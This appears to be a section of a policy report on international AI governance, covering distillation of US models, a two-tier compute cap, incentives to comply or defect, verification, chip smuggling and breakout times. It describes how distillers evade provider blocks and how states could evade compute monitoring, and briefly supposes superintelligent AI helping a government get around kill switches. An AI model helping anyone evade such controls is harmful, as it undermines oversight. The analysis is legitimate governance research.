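Customers can distil a model without breaking into anything, by sending it many questions and training their own model on the good answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's models further.

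Training a student model by distillation takes little compute. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil its R1 model into smaller ones, by Epoch AI's count. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on that many tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a four-hundredth of MAGIC's cap.

The United States and China argued about distillation for much of 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could easily reach.

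In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The advisory describes resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide who is sending requests. When an American company blocks one route, the requests switch automatically to another. The Chinese companies also check the answers for signs that the provider has tampered with them.

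Nobody disputes that distillation happens, and it is not illegal, but sources disagree about how much it explains why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of requests does not show how much a model gained from the answers, so it cannot settle this. Some of the advisory's dates also seem inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch.

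The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. American officials had made this accusation by July, when Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for it. Nathan Lambert, who helps to build open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing.

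Distillation may transfer only part of what a model can do. A student that imitates a stronger model learns what that model did in the situations it reached. When the student makes a mistake, it enters a situation it has seen no example of, which makes another mistake more likely. If it makes an unrecoverable error in 1 per cent of steps, it finishes a 10-step task 90 per cent of the time and a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own errors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses this difference to argue that a distilled model can come close to the original on benchmarks and still do much worse on long tasks.

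How much ability transfers also varies by subject. One of DeepSeek's distilled models has 1.5 billion weights, while R1 uses 37 billion for each token. The small model scored 84 per cent on competition mathematics, against R1's 97. On graduate-level science questions it scored 34 per cent, against R1's 72 and about 25 for guessing.

Lambert thinks that distillation helps most when a developer first moves into an area where the American companies are far ahead, and that a long process of further training follows. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, judges the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek to be negligible. The much larger numbers of exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026)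 argues that Chinese companies would not suffer massively if they lost access altogether. In an April memo, the White House accused China of distilling on an industrial scale but still said that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and money without being the main cause of their progress.

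The answer matters for a two-tier regime because today's followers learn from models that the leaders sell. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If the US official is right, a joint laboratory that sold no access would have a much longer lead than the present gap of a few months suggests. If the sceptics are right, it would gain less by withholding access, and its members would still lose the use of its models.

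A compute cap would limit some of the training that distillation cannot replace. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, and Interconnects notes that another model's attempts cannot replace them. As long as regulators counted this stage towards the threshold, a capped developer could copy a good starting point but could not lawfully do unlimited reinforcement learning afterwards. The cap would help less against a narrow skill that transfers through distillation as well as mathematics does. If hacking turned out to be such a skill, a modest model could learn much of it from a stronger model's answers alone.

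### Security against sharing

Distillation is the easiest of these routes to close, since the laboratory could refuse to sell access to its models. But states would accept a cap partly because the laboratory promises them a share of its benefits, and model access is the most obvious way to provide it.

MAGIC's first products, specialised scientific tools, would be fairly safe to share, because a developer could learn little from a protein tool beyond how to predict protein shapes. They would also be worth much less to a member than a general model that could do office work. Forethought's Intelsat plan would share more, selling cheap, restricted access even to non-members in good standing. Its customers could therefore distil the laboratory's models by training their own on the outputs.

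The laboratory could make distillation harder by hiding its models' reasoning, which would hardly affect ordinary users. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A company can do this to an anonymous account, but it would be a serious matter for an international body to give a member's hospitals worse answers because of a suspicion, especially since the method works only if the customer doesn't know about it.

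Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the nine founders, which would protect a model much better in storage than in use. A thief who obtained five of the nine pieces would have nothing usable. However, computers normally need the decrypted weights to run a model, so the project's data centres would contain usable copies while serving customers, and the plan would spread those data centres over several countries.

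More members mean more people with access and more governments that might misuse that access. Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of an international project compared with an American one. MAGIC would keep most of its members out of the most advanced research for the same reason.

Including a state also reduces its motive to steal the weights, because a state that already receives profits and access has less need of its own copy. Under Forethought's plan, a state that launched a cyberattack on a member would risk losing those benefits. China is the hardest case. If it stayed outside, it would have the strongest reason to steal the weights and one of the best intelligence services for doing so. Joining would put some of its scientists and officials inside the laboratory, so membership would make the weights safer only if China valued its share more than sole control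 of a copy.

### The case for letting some of it out

A laboratory that never leaked would pose a different danger, because whoever controlled it would have the only systems of their kind. Some spread of the technology would limit that power and give outsiders the knowledge to criticise the laboratory's work. The original Intelsat shared its technical information with its members. An AI laboratory modelled on it could share some information but withhold the rest, such as complete sets of model weights.

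This is a good argument for planned release, but not for tolerating leaks. Stolen weights would go to whoever had the best spies, most likely a large and already powerful state. That state might act as a check on the laboratory's owners, but citizens and small countries would gain nothing, and nobody could examine how the state used the model.

Governments can also compensate for a planned release. If the laboratory publishes a method that makes training twice as efficient, they can halve the compute threshold the same day, so that national developers can't build more capable models than before. If a method leaks in secret, governments don't know they need to act. Changing the threshold would not help if model weights leaked.

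## Why a state would accept being capped

A state that accepts the cap gives up the right to train the strongest models itself, and depends for them on a laboratory it controls only partly or not at all. What a state loses depends on how advanced its own AI developers are. The United States would give up a national lead, and China might have to stop while it was still behind. Brazil, which has no frontier developer, would give up an option it could hardly use alone.

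### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

The draft treaty for Forethought's Intelsat plan sets out the most detailed bargain. Non-members are "in good standing" if they respect the training threshold and do not attack members.

| | Members | Non-members in good standing | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | In proportion to investment, plus part of a reserved 10 per cent | Part of the reserved 10 per cent | None |
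| Use of the project's models | Paid access to those the project opens | The same | None |
| Advanced chips | May buy them | No promise | None |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence | Votes in proportion to shares, for countries only | None promised | None |

Countries would share half of the reserved 10 per cent equally and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, Brazil would get about 0.16 per cent of the profits and China about 0.9 per cent. With profits of $1 trillion a year, Brazil would receive $1.6 billion, or less than $8 a person. Brazil would pay nothing for this, whereas the United States would have to invest to earn its 52 per cent. Even so, the money alone would not persuade many governments. The treaty also promises "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but does not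 specify who would decide what is fair.

The threat of exclusion probably matters more. Other proposals use it too. Scholefield and colleagues describe one in which an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They think this could be a powerful incentive if the United States and China both adopted it. If either stayed out, an excluded state would have another supplier.

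MAGIC makes a simpler offer. Every signatory would get a share of the benefits, but only a few would take part in the most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect states to accept these terms because the alternative is a race between foreign companies, in which they would have no say and might suffer some of the worst damage. The proposal has no formula for dividing the profits from automating ordinary work, which would be harder to share than MAGIC's scientific tools.

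### What the leading power would get

It is hard to compensate a country for giving up a lead. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. States that renounced biological weapons, for example, could rely on nuclear ones. Emery‑Xu et al. think limits would be easiest to agree before any country was far ahead.

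MacAskill proposes leaving the United States with most of the control. It would share the costs, get first claim on advanced chips and recruit foreign researchers who might refuse to work for a purely American project. Its partners could also pressure it. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need, and others could close their markets to American AI or threaten to supply China instead. MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close.

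A state with a technological lead has chosen to share it before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States set up a joint satellite system in 1964, although it had the technology and money to build one alone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. AI has much greater military value than communications satellites had, so the United States would have more reason to keep it to itself.

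American companies would lose the right to sell the most capable models, which is probably the most valuable part of their market. One of them might win the project's contract, and the others could buy shares in its profits. They could also build products on the project's models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a similar argument for the partnership it proposes, comparing shared models to public utilities that let private firms specialise in more valuable work. That argument is reasonable for a company that makes applications, but a company that now trains its own frontier models would become a customer of the body that replaced it, and would probably lobby against the treaty.

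Such a company would object much more strongly to MAGIC's threshold than to one of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would hardly affect it at first. The United States might accept Intelsat for AGI because the plan would constrain it so little, and other countries might distrust the plan for the same reason.

### A global cap or one bloc's cap

MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as one. Membership would still offer China one large benefit, the right to buy advanced chips that American export controls now restrict.

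China would gain little power by accepting the cap. Even if it bought all the shares on sale, it would hold about 24 per cent of the vote, less than the third it would need to block a major decision alone. Only founders would have access to the kill switches or hold pieces of the encrypted weights. China would therefore have to trust its main rival with a technology that might decide the balance of power between them.

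If China refused to join, the regime would be a cap within one bloc, combined with a trade embargo. A Japanese company could not train a model above the threshold to automate AI research, but a Chinese company could, if it had the chips. The joint laboratory would then be racing China and less free to pause. The *Blueprint* counts nearly five times as much AI computing power in the United States as in China in October 2025. If the laboratory's training runs were larger in the same proportion, it could pause for about 17 months before China caught up if methods improved threefold a year, or about eight months if they improved tenfold.

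The original Intelsat survived without its main rival, the Soviet Union, which launched a competing system in 1971. That system, Intersputnik, remained small. As Forethought explains, the Soviet Union had little need for an international network because most of its long-distance communications were domestic. China has far stronger reasons to build advanced AI than the Soviet Union had to build Intersputnik.

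Other designs give China a larger role. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest it could champion MAGIC together with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide halt under an agreement led by the two countries, which would be the first members of its executive council. A halt could be easier for China to accept in one respect, since no exempt laboratory would be moving further ahead of it. But these arrangements would leave most other countries following rules written largely by two powers.

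### Comply or defect

A state that accepts the cap can change its mind after signing, especially if it learns to make its own chips. Suppose that winning a race to superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and a catastrophe would be a loss of 200. Complying is worth 10 to a state that imports its chips, but only 6 to one that makes its own and has less need of the treaty's supplies. Defecting raises the importer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the self-sufficient state's by 20. For either state, it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 points, an expected loss of 4. Defecting is therefore worth 1 to the importer, which does better by complying, and 16 to the self-sufficient state, which does better by defecting.

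| State | Comply | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on imported chips | 10 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Makes its own chips | 6 | 20 − 4 = 16 |

With these invented numbers, the importer complies and the self-sufficient state defects. China is now closer to the importer, because it struggles to produce the most advanced chips in large quantities. If its factories improve, it could become self-sufficient without any change of government or policy. The United States is harder to place, since it designs the leading chips but depends on Taiwan to make them.

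Cutting off a state's chips makes defection less attractive at first, but it also gives the state a strong reason to build its own chip factories. A treaty meant to last would need to offer China benefits that its own factories could not replace, such as votes, senior posts in the laboratory and access to the laboratory's best models.

Beliefs about danger matter as much as access to chips. If the self-sufficient state thought defecting would raise the risk of catastrophe by 8 points instead of 2, the expected loss would be 16, so defecting would be worth only 4 and the state would comply. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model of two rival blocs to make the same general point, that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. The paper also examines how much defecting first would improve a side's chance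 of winning. An agreement that is easy to leave may be fairly stable if leaving first brings little advantage, presumably because the other side can resume work just as quickly.

By that test, a two-tier regime has one advantage over an equal cap. Capped states would be less tempted to defect, because they would start well behind the joint laboratory and might have little chance of overtaking it. However, the states that host the laboratory's computers would be more tempted to seize it, because doing so would put them far ahead of everyone else.

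### Middle powers and AI of their own

The *Blueprint* says that countries without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can raise prices, withhold the best models or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, their economies and armies may fall behind. The *Blueprint* recommends a joint programme and rejects three alternatives: closed foreign models, which can be cut off; open models, which lag behind the frontier; and national companies, which are expensive and duplicate one another's work.

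The programme would start from a weak position, because the European Union has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States has about 75 per cent. The paper projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. It argues that the partners could pool these costs and attract researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The programme would reduce the partners' dependence but not end it, because they would still need American chips.

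Whether a two-tier regime would allow such a programme depends on the threshold. The EU plans several "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. At 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second, a gigafactory would take about two months to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in Intelsat for AGI, which would leave the partners plenty of room, but only 83 minutes to reach MAGIC's limit.

Recent decisions suggest that governments and companies want to develop their own AI, which they could still do below the cap. *Canada's AI Playbook* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) says that Canada chose sovereign capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues over comprehensive AI legislation. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that the two AI companies agreed in September 2026 to merge, subject to regulatory approval, in order to rival OpenAI and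 Anthropic. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve some independence.

A cap may conflict with only part of what governments mean by sovereignty. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, separates control of data centres, the ability to train frontier models and the right to make national rules. A cap directly limits only the second. A country could still own its data centres, regulate AI as it liked and adapt open models to its languages and public services, which Stauffacher thinks would bring most of the benefit for development at a fraction of the cost.

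Owning the computers gives a state security that access to a foreign laboratory's models does not. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A country whose hospitals relied on the joint laboratory's data centres would be exposed in the same way.

Stauffacher would make binding rules only for the most extreme risks, and expects most countries to reject even those if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The rules would treat American, Chinese, European and open models the same way, because obligations would depend on what a system can do, not who built it. A two-tier regime breaks that principle by exempting one laboratory. Its supporters would have to persuade middle powers that a share in the laboratory was worth more than equal treatment.

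### Promises that fall due after AGI

Most of the benefits would arrive only after the joint laboratory had succeeded, when its owners would least need anyone else's cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action by making it impossible or very harmful to oneself to back out. A commitment is credible if others believe it will be kept. A country that controlled superintelligence might suffer no serious harm from breaking its word. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with such a decisive advantage.

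The original Intelsat shows that a leader can honour a promise to share power, and that a lower status in a treaty need not be permanent. Its 1964 interim agreement gave the United States more than half of the votes but required a later renegotiation. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and set up a procedure for approving regional systems, which the interim agreement had ruled out. But in 1964 all parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An AI lead might grow, and MacAskill's plan would let the parties delay the permanent settlement until five years after AGI, when capped states may have nothing left to bargain with.

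Ownership has the same weakness. *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's plan to let investors around the world buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Critics doubt that even the US government could credibly promise to respect foreign shareholders' rights. Bostrom replies that this makes the plan less likely to happen but no less desirable, and points to the strong demand for American bonds. But investors trust those bonds partly because the United States will want to borrow again, and a government with superintelligence might not need foreign investors again.

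Physical control offers better protection than a legal promise. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest requiring electronic keys from several countries to start a training run, or putting the laboratory where any major power could attack it. MacAskill's kill switches and divided model weights serve a similar purpose, but they would protect the nine founders much better than Brazil or China. They also have to work against a government that might have superintelligent AI helping it get around them.

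Capped states could ask for compensation in advance. Stauffacher notes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology they promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and concludes that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early". Early access to models would help, but the laboratory could withdraw it later. Chips and data centres on a state's own territory are much harder to take back, but they are also what the state would need to break the cap.

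## How cheating would be detected and what it would gain

A state with enough chips of its own can start an illegal training run at any time. Breakout time is the time from its decision to cross the threshold until it has a usable system. Other governments can enforce the cap only if they can notice the attempt, agree on what is happening and stop it within that time.

### A worked example

As before, D is the FLOP needed to train a dangerous system with current methods, and C is the threshold. A state that breaks out can simply order a capped developer to continue training a model that has lawfully reached C. Therefore

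breakout time = preparation + (D − C) ÷ (chips × useful operations per chip per second) + finishing

Let D be 10²⁷ FLOP and C be 5 × 10²⁶. The state lawfully holds 100,000 chips, as many as one of the EU's planned gigafactories. Each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 50 per cent utilisation, the rate Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, so it does 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The remaining 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the run then take 2.5 million seconds, or 4.1 weeks. If preparation and finishing take two weeks each, the breakout time is 8.1 weeks.

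| Change from the example | Training, in weeks | Breakout time, in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Threshold lowered to 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.4 | 11.4 |
| Threshold lowered to 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Permitted stock cut to 25,000 chips | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Permitted stock cut to 10,000 chips | 41 | 45 |
| Methods ten times as efficient, threshold cut tenfold to match | 0.4 | 4.4 |

Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because at most it forces the state to do the whole run illegally. Cutting the number of chips has no such limit. The last row is the most worrying because the breakout time falls by almost half even though governments have kept the ceiling unchanged. This happens because a run on the same chips now needs only a tenth of the operations. To prevent this, governments would have to reduce the permitted stock of chips as well as the threshold.

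Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI limits how many chips a member may own. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the state's stock grew at that rate, training time would fall from 4.1 weeks to 1.7 within a year.

Suppose that monitors raise an alarm one week after the illegal training starts, inspectors take two weeks to confirm it, and governments need three more to agree on a response and carry it out. Counting the two weeks of preparation, governments would stop the run at the end of week 8, about a day before the state has its system. They would be more than three weeks too late after the tenfold improvement in methods, but would have 37 weeks to spare if the state had a stock of 10,000 chips. Real runs often go wrong, which would give inspectors more time, but a state in a hurry could skip most of the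 finishing.

### Why a halt is easier to police

If a treaty switched off every AI chip, inspectors would only have to check that the machines had no power. Barnett describes this as a last resort for states that do not trust any subtler form of monitoring. A shutdown would also end the economic benefits of running existing models. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is milder, so its inspectors would face some of the same difficulties as inspectors in a two-tier regime. But it restricts research on better methods and leaves nobody with a lawful reason to operate a large training cluster.

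In a two-tier regime with a high threshold, companies have the clusters and staff needed for an illegal run and use them every day for similar work. An illegal run might differ from a lawful one only by lasting another month. Inspectors therefore need a running total of the compute used to train each model, including any earlier training.

The joint laboratory also adds work for inspectors. Some data centres will be allowed to host training above the threshold, and inspectors must check that the host government has not taken over these sites. If the laboratory hires a contractor that also sells its own models, inspectors must check that the contractor keeps its work for the laboratory separate from its own business.

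### The proposed checks

Inspectors have to know what the declared chips are doing and whether anyone has undeclared ones. The easiest place to start is the factory, because a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, using lithography machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten explains, the factories would supply only licensed customers, and American and Chinese auditors would check that new chips went to data centres open to both countries.

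Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, with challenge inspections when something seems suspicious. Owners would then have to move large clusters into monitored data centres. Monitoring small devices is much less urgent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, far too many for a government to use secretly.

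Inside a monitored data centre, the main task is to distinguish training from inference, and permitted training from forbidden training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips, including the user, the model and the data, and publish how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. The plan is for a slowdown among companies, but a two-tier regime would need similar records. They argue that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors.

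An error of that size might be tolerable. If 6 per cent of the state's 100,000 chips were used for the forbidden run without the auditors noticing, training would take 69 weeks instead of four. But after a tenfold improvement in methods, the same run would take only seven weeks, so auditing that is good enough when the treaty begins may be inadequate a few years later.

Much of the technology is unfinished. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, presents its design for critics to find flaws in on paper before laboratory testing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, is more optimistic and describes approaches it considers workable, but it expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile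 devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

Military sites could pose a similar problem. Barnett points out that governments may keep AI chips in secret data centres and refuse to let inspectors in. Even an honest state would then struggle to prove that it had no hidden project. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, though he doubts that leaders would accept equivalent inspections for AI today.

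### Smuggled chips

American export controls on advanced chips show how hard it is to track hardware after it is sold. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang*, he said that Nvidia had developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

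The senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that denies wrongdoing. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months later. That delay is longer than the breakout time in most rows of the table. A treaty with inspectors on site should work faster than a supplier reviewing a customer, but the delay suggests that suspicion may not lead quickly to action.

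Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total. Publicly reported allegations, most of them unproven in court, account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

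Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second at 50 per cent utilisation. If a government gathered 660,000 of them in one place, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two and a half weeks. But the chips are probably spread among many buyers, and most are presumably doing ordinary commercial work.

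A chip's location does not show who is using it, either. In his opening statement at a hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI notes that American rules generally permit this. Under a two-tier treaty, a register of chips would also have to record who rents them.

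### Secret projects in Plan A

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The forecasters put the chance that a secret project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent. They worry much more that the deal itself will collapse or seriously weaken by then, which they consider about 50 per cent likely.

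Plan A relies partly on sales records to find chips, so the figure of 98.5 per cent looks optimistic for China if a third of the country's computing power was smuggled in. Smuggling hides chips from the American government more than from the Chinese government, which could declare them if it wanted the deal. If it were planning a breakout instead, it would have a large stock of chips that no supplier could help inspectors find.

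The estimate also doesn't apply neatly to a two-tier regime. In the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in just over three weeks. The forecasters expect the project to be slow because progress beyond today's systems takes so much compute. Plan A would therefore rely more on larger computers than on better methods, which a secret project could copy. A cap on training compute would instead push companies to find better methods, since that is the main way left to improve their models.

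### How governments could lose control for good

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. It identifies 15 pathways to that outcome, in four groups, and assesses how reversible each would be.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
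| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer reasoning | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Building them; releasing them; releasing models that can run autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

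These are judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. Knowledge of an algorithm can't be undone the way a government's decision about inspections can. A two-tier regime deliberately leaves some of the least reversible pathways open, because capped developers keep improving their methods and the joint laboratory may build the kind of model that Barnett thinks nobody should build.

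Barnett sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, for example, and governments might find out only afterwards. He therefore recommends measures that cost little now:

- Find existing stocks of chips, and require new chips to report their location reliably in order to work.
- Steer small buyers towards renting computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips.
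- Keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
- Pay for monitoring technology that could withstand an attack by a state.
- Make companies report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their chips, and protect whistleblowers.
- Begin exchanges between the United States and China about where their data centres are and what their AI can do.

Nearly all of this would help a two-tier regime as much as it would help a halt. But following the advice on renting could make it harder to strike a bargain with capped states, because many of them would want computers on their own territory.

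### Stopping a breakout

Sanctions are probably too slow to interrupt a training run that takes a few weeks. Under Forethought's Intelsat plan, members would first have to vote on them, and a state refused more chips could still use those it already has. Sanctions work mainly by deterring cheating, but a state that expects its new system to make it dominant may not care much about lost trade.

Shut-off switches work faster than punishment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes preventing violations from punishing them afterwards, with fines or chip seizures, for example. Its preventive measures include chips that cannot exceed a set number of operations and chips that need a licence to keep running. If each licence lasted two weeks, a state that expelled the inspectors would lose the use of its chips within that time, well before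 the breakout time of 8.1 weeks had passed. Other governments would not have to agree on a punishment, because they could decline to renew the licences.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes. The political problem may be worse. A foreign body that could stop a breakout could also shut down the computers that a country's banks and hospitals depend on, and few governments would willingly give it that power.

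Force is the remaining option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects to discourage it from seeking dominance. In a two-tier regime, a country outside the joint laboratory could also threaten the laboratory itself, because it might see the project as a bid for dominance that justifies sabotage.

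Leaders may also hesitate to carry out such threats. Barnett thinks that governments frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. That inference is weaker under a two-tier regime than under a halt, because the governments that own the laboratory would have restrained only their companies and would still be building more powerful systems together.

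### When the laboratory's lead deters a breakout

If the joint laboratory has a long lead, a breakout is less rewarding for a state that wants to overtake everyone else. If the laboratory's best model took 10²⁹ FLOP to train, the state with 100,000 chips would need about 16 years to match it using the same methods. The state's run of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave it a hundredfold behind in training compute and would anger its neighbours.

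The international laboratory's lead does much less to deter a state that wants one particular weapon, such as an engineered pathogen. Deterring that state requires detection and a credible response, however far ahead the laboratory is.

A short lead offers little deterrence of either kind, particularly during a pause. If the laboratory paused at 10²⁷ FLOP to study its model, the state in the example could catch up in about eight weeks. The laboratory's owners would be reluctant to pause unless they trusted the inspectors to warn them early enough, so verification affects the laboratory's behaviour as well as that of capped developers.

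The laboratory's lead can also provoke a breakout by a state that expects the lead to become permanent and has no share in it. Such a state might accept a large risk now if it believes its position will be hopeless in two years. The danger is greatest when the laboratory is close to a decisive capability but a breakout could still bring the state near parity. If parity is already out of reach, the state may prefer to attack the laboratory or steal its models.

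In a paper on international security, OpenAI lists capability thresholds that "flip deterrence dynamics" among the characteristics of AI that matter most. It imagines AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, giving navies capabilities by 2040 that they had not expected until much later. A nuclear power that relied on hidden submarines would have good reason to fear a laboratory working on such a system, even if the laboratory had never threatened it.

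Governments could reduce that fear by keeping the laboratory out of military work and letting capped states inspect it. A promise alone would not be enough, because a general model good at physics and engineering could help with undersea sensing even if nobody had built it for that purpose. Inspectors from the capped states would need to see what the laboratory's computers were doing, just as the laboratory's owners would want to inspect computers in the capped states.

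## Nuclear agreements with unequal limits

Governments have argued since 1946 about which nuclear work a country may do for itself. The earliest plan, which never came into force, would have been almost a two-tier regime, with an international body doing the dangerous work and every country free to do the rest. Later agreements set unequal limits by dividing countries into two classes or by giving one country its own numerical limits.

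### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary, to study the control of atomic energy. Five consultants did the technical work. David Lilienthal, the chairman of a public power authority, led them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of their report.

The plan in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was for an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that alone would do all "intrinsically dangerous" nuclear work. Nations, companies and universities could do everything else under licence, with little inspection. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report divides the field as follows:

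| Dangerous, for the Authority alone | Safe, open to nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured material |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Running power reactors on denatured material, with some supervision |
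| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

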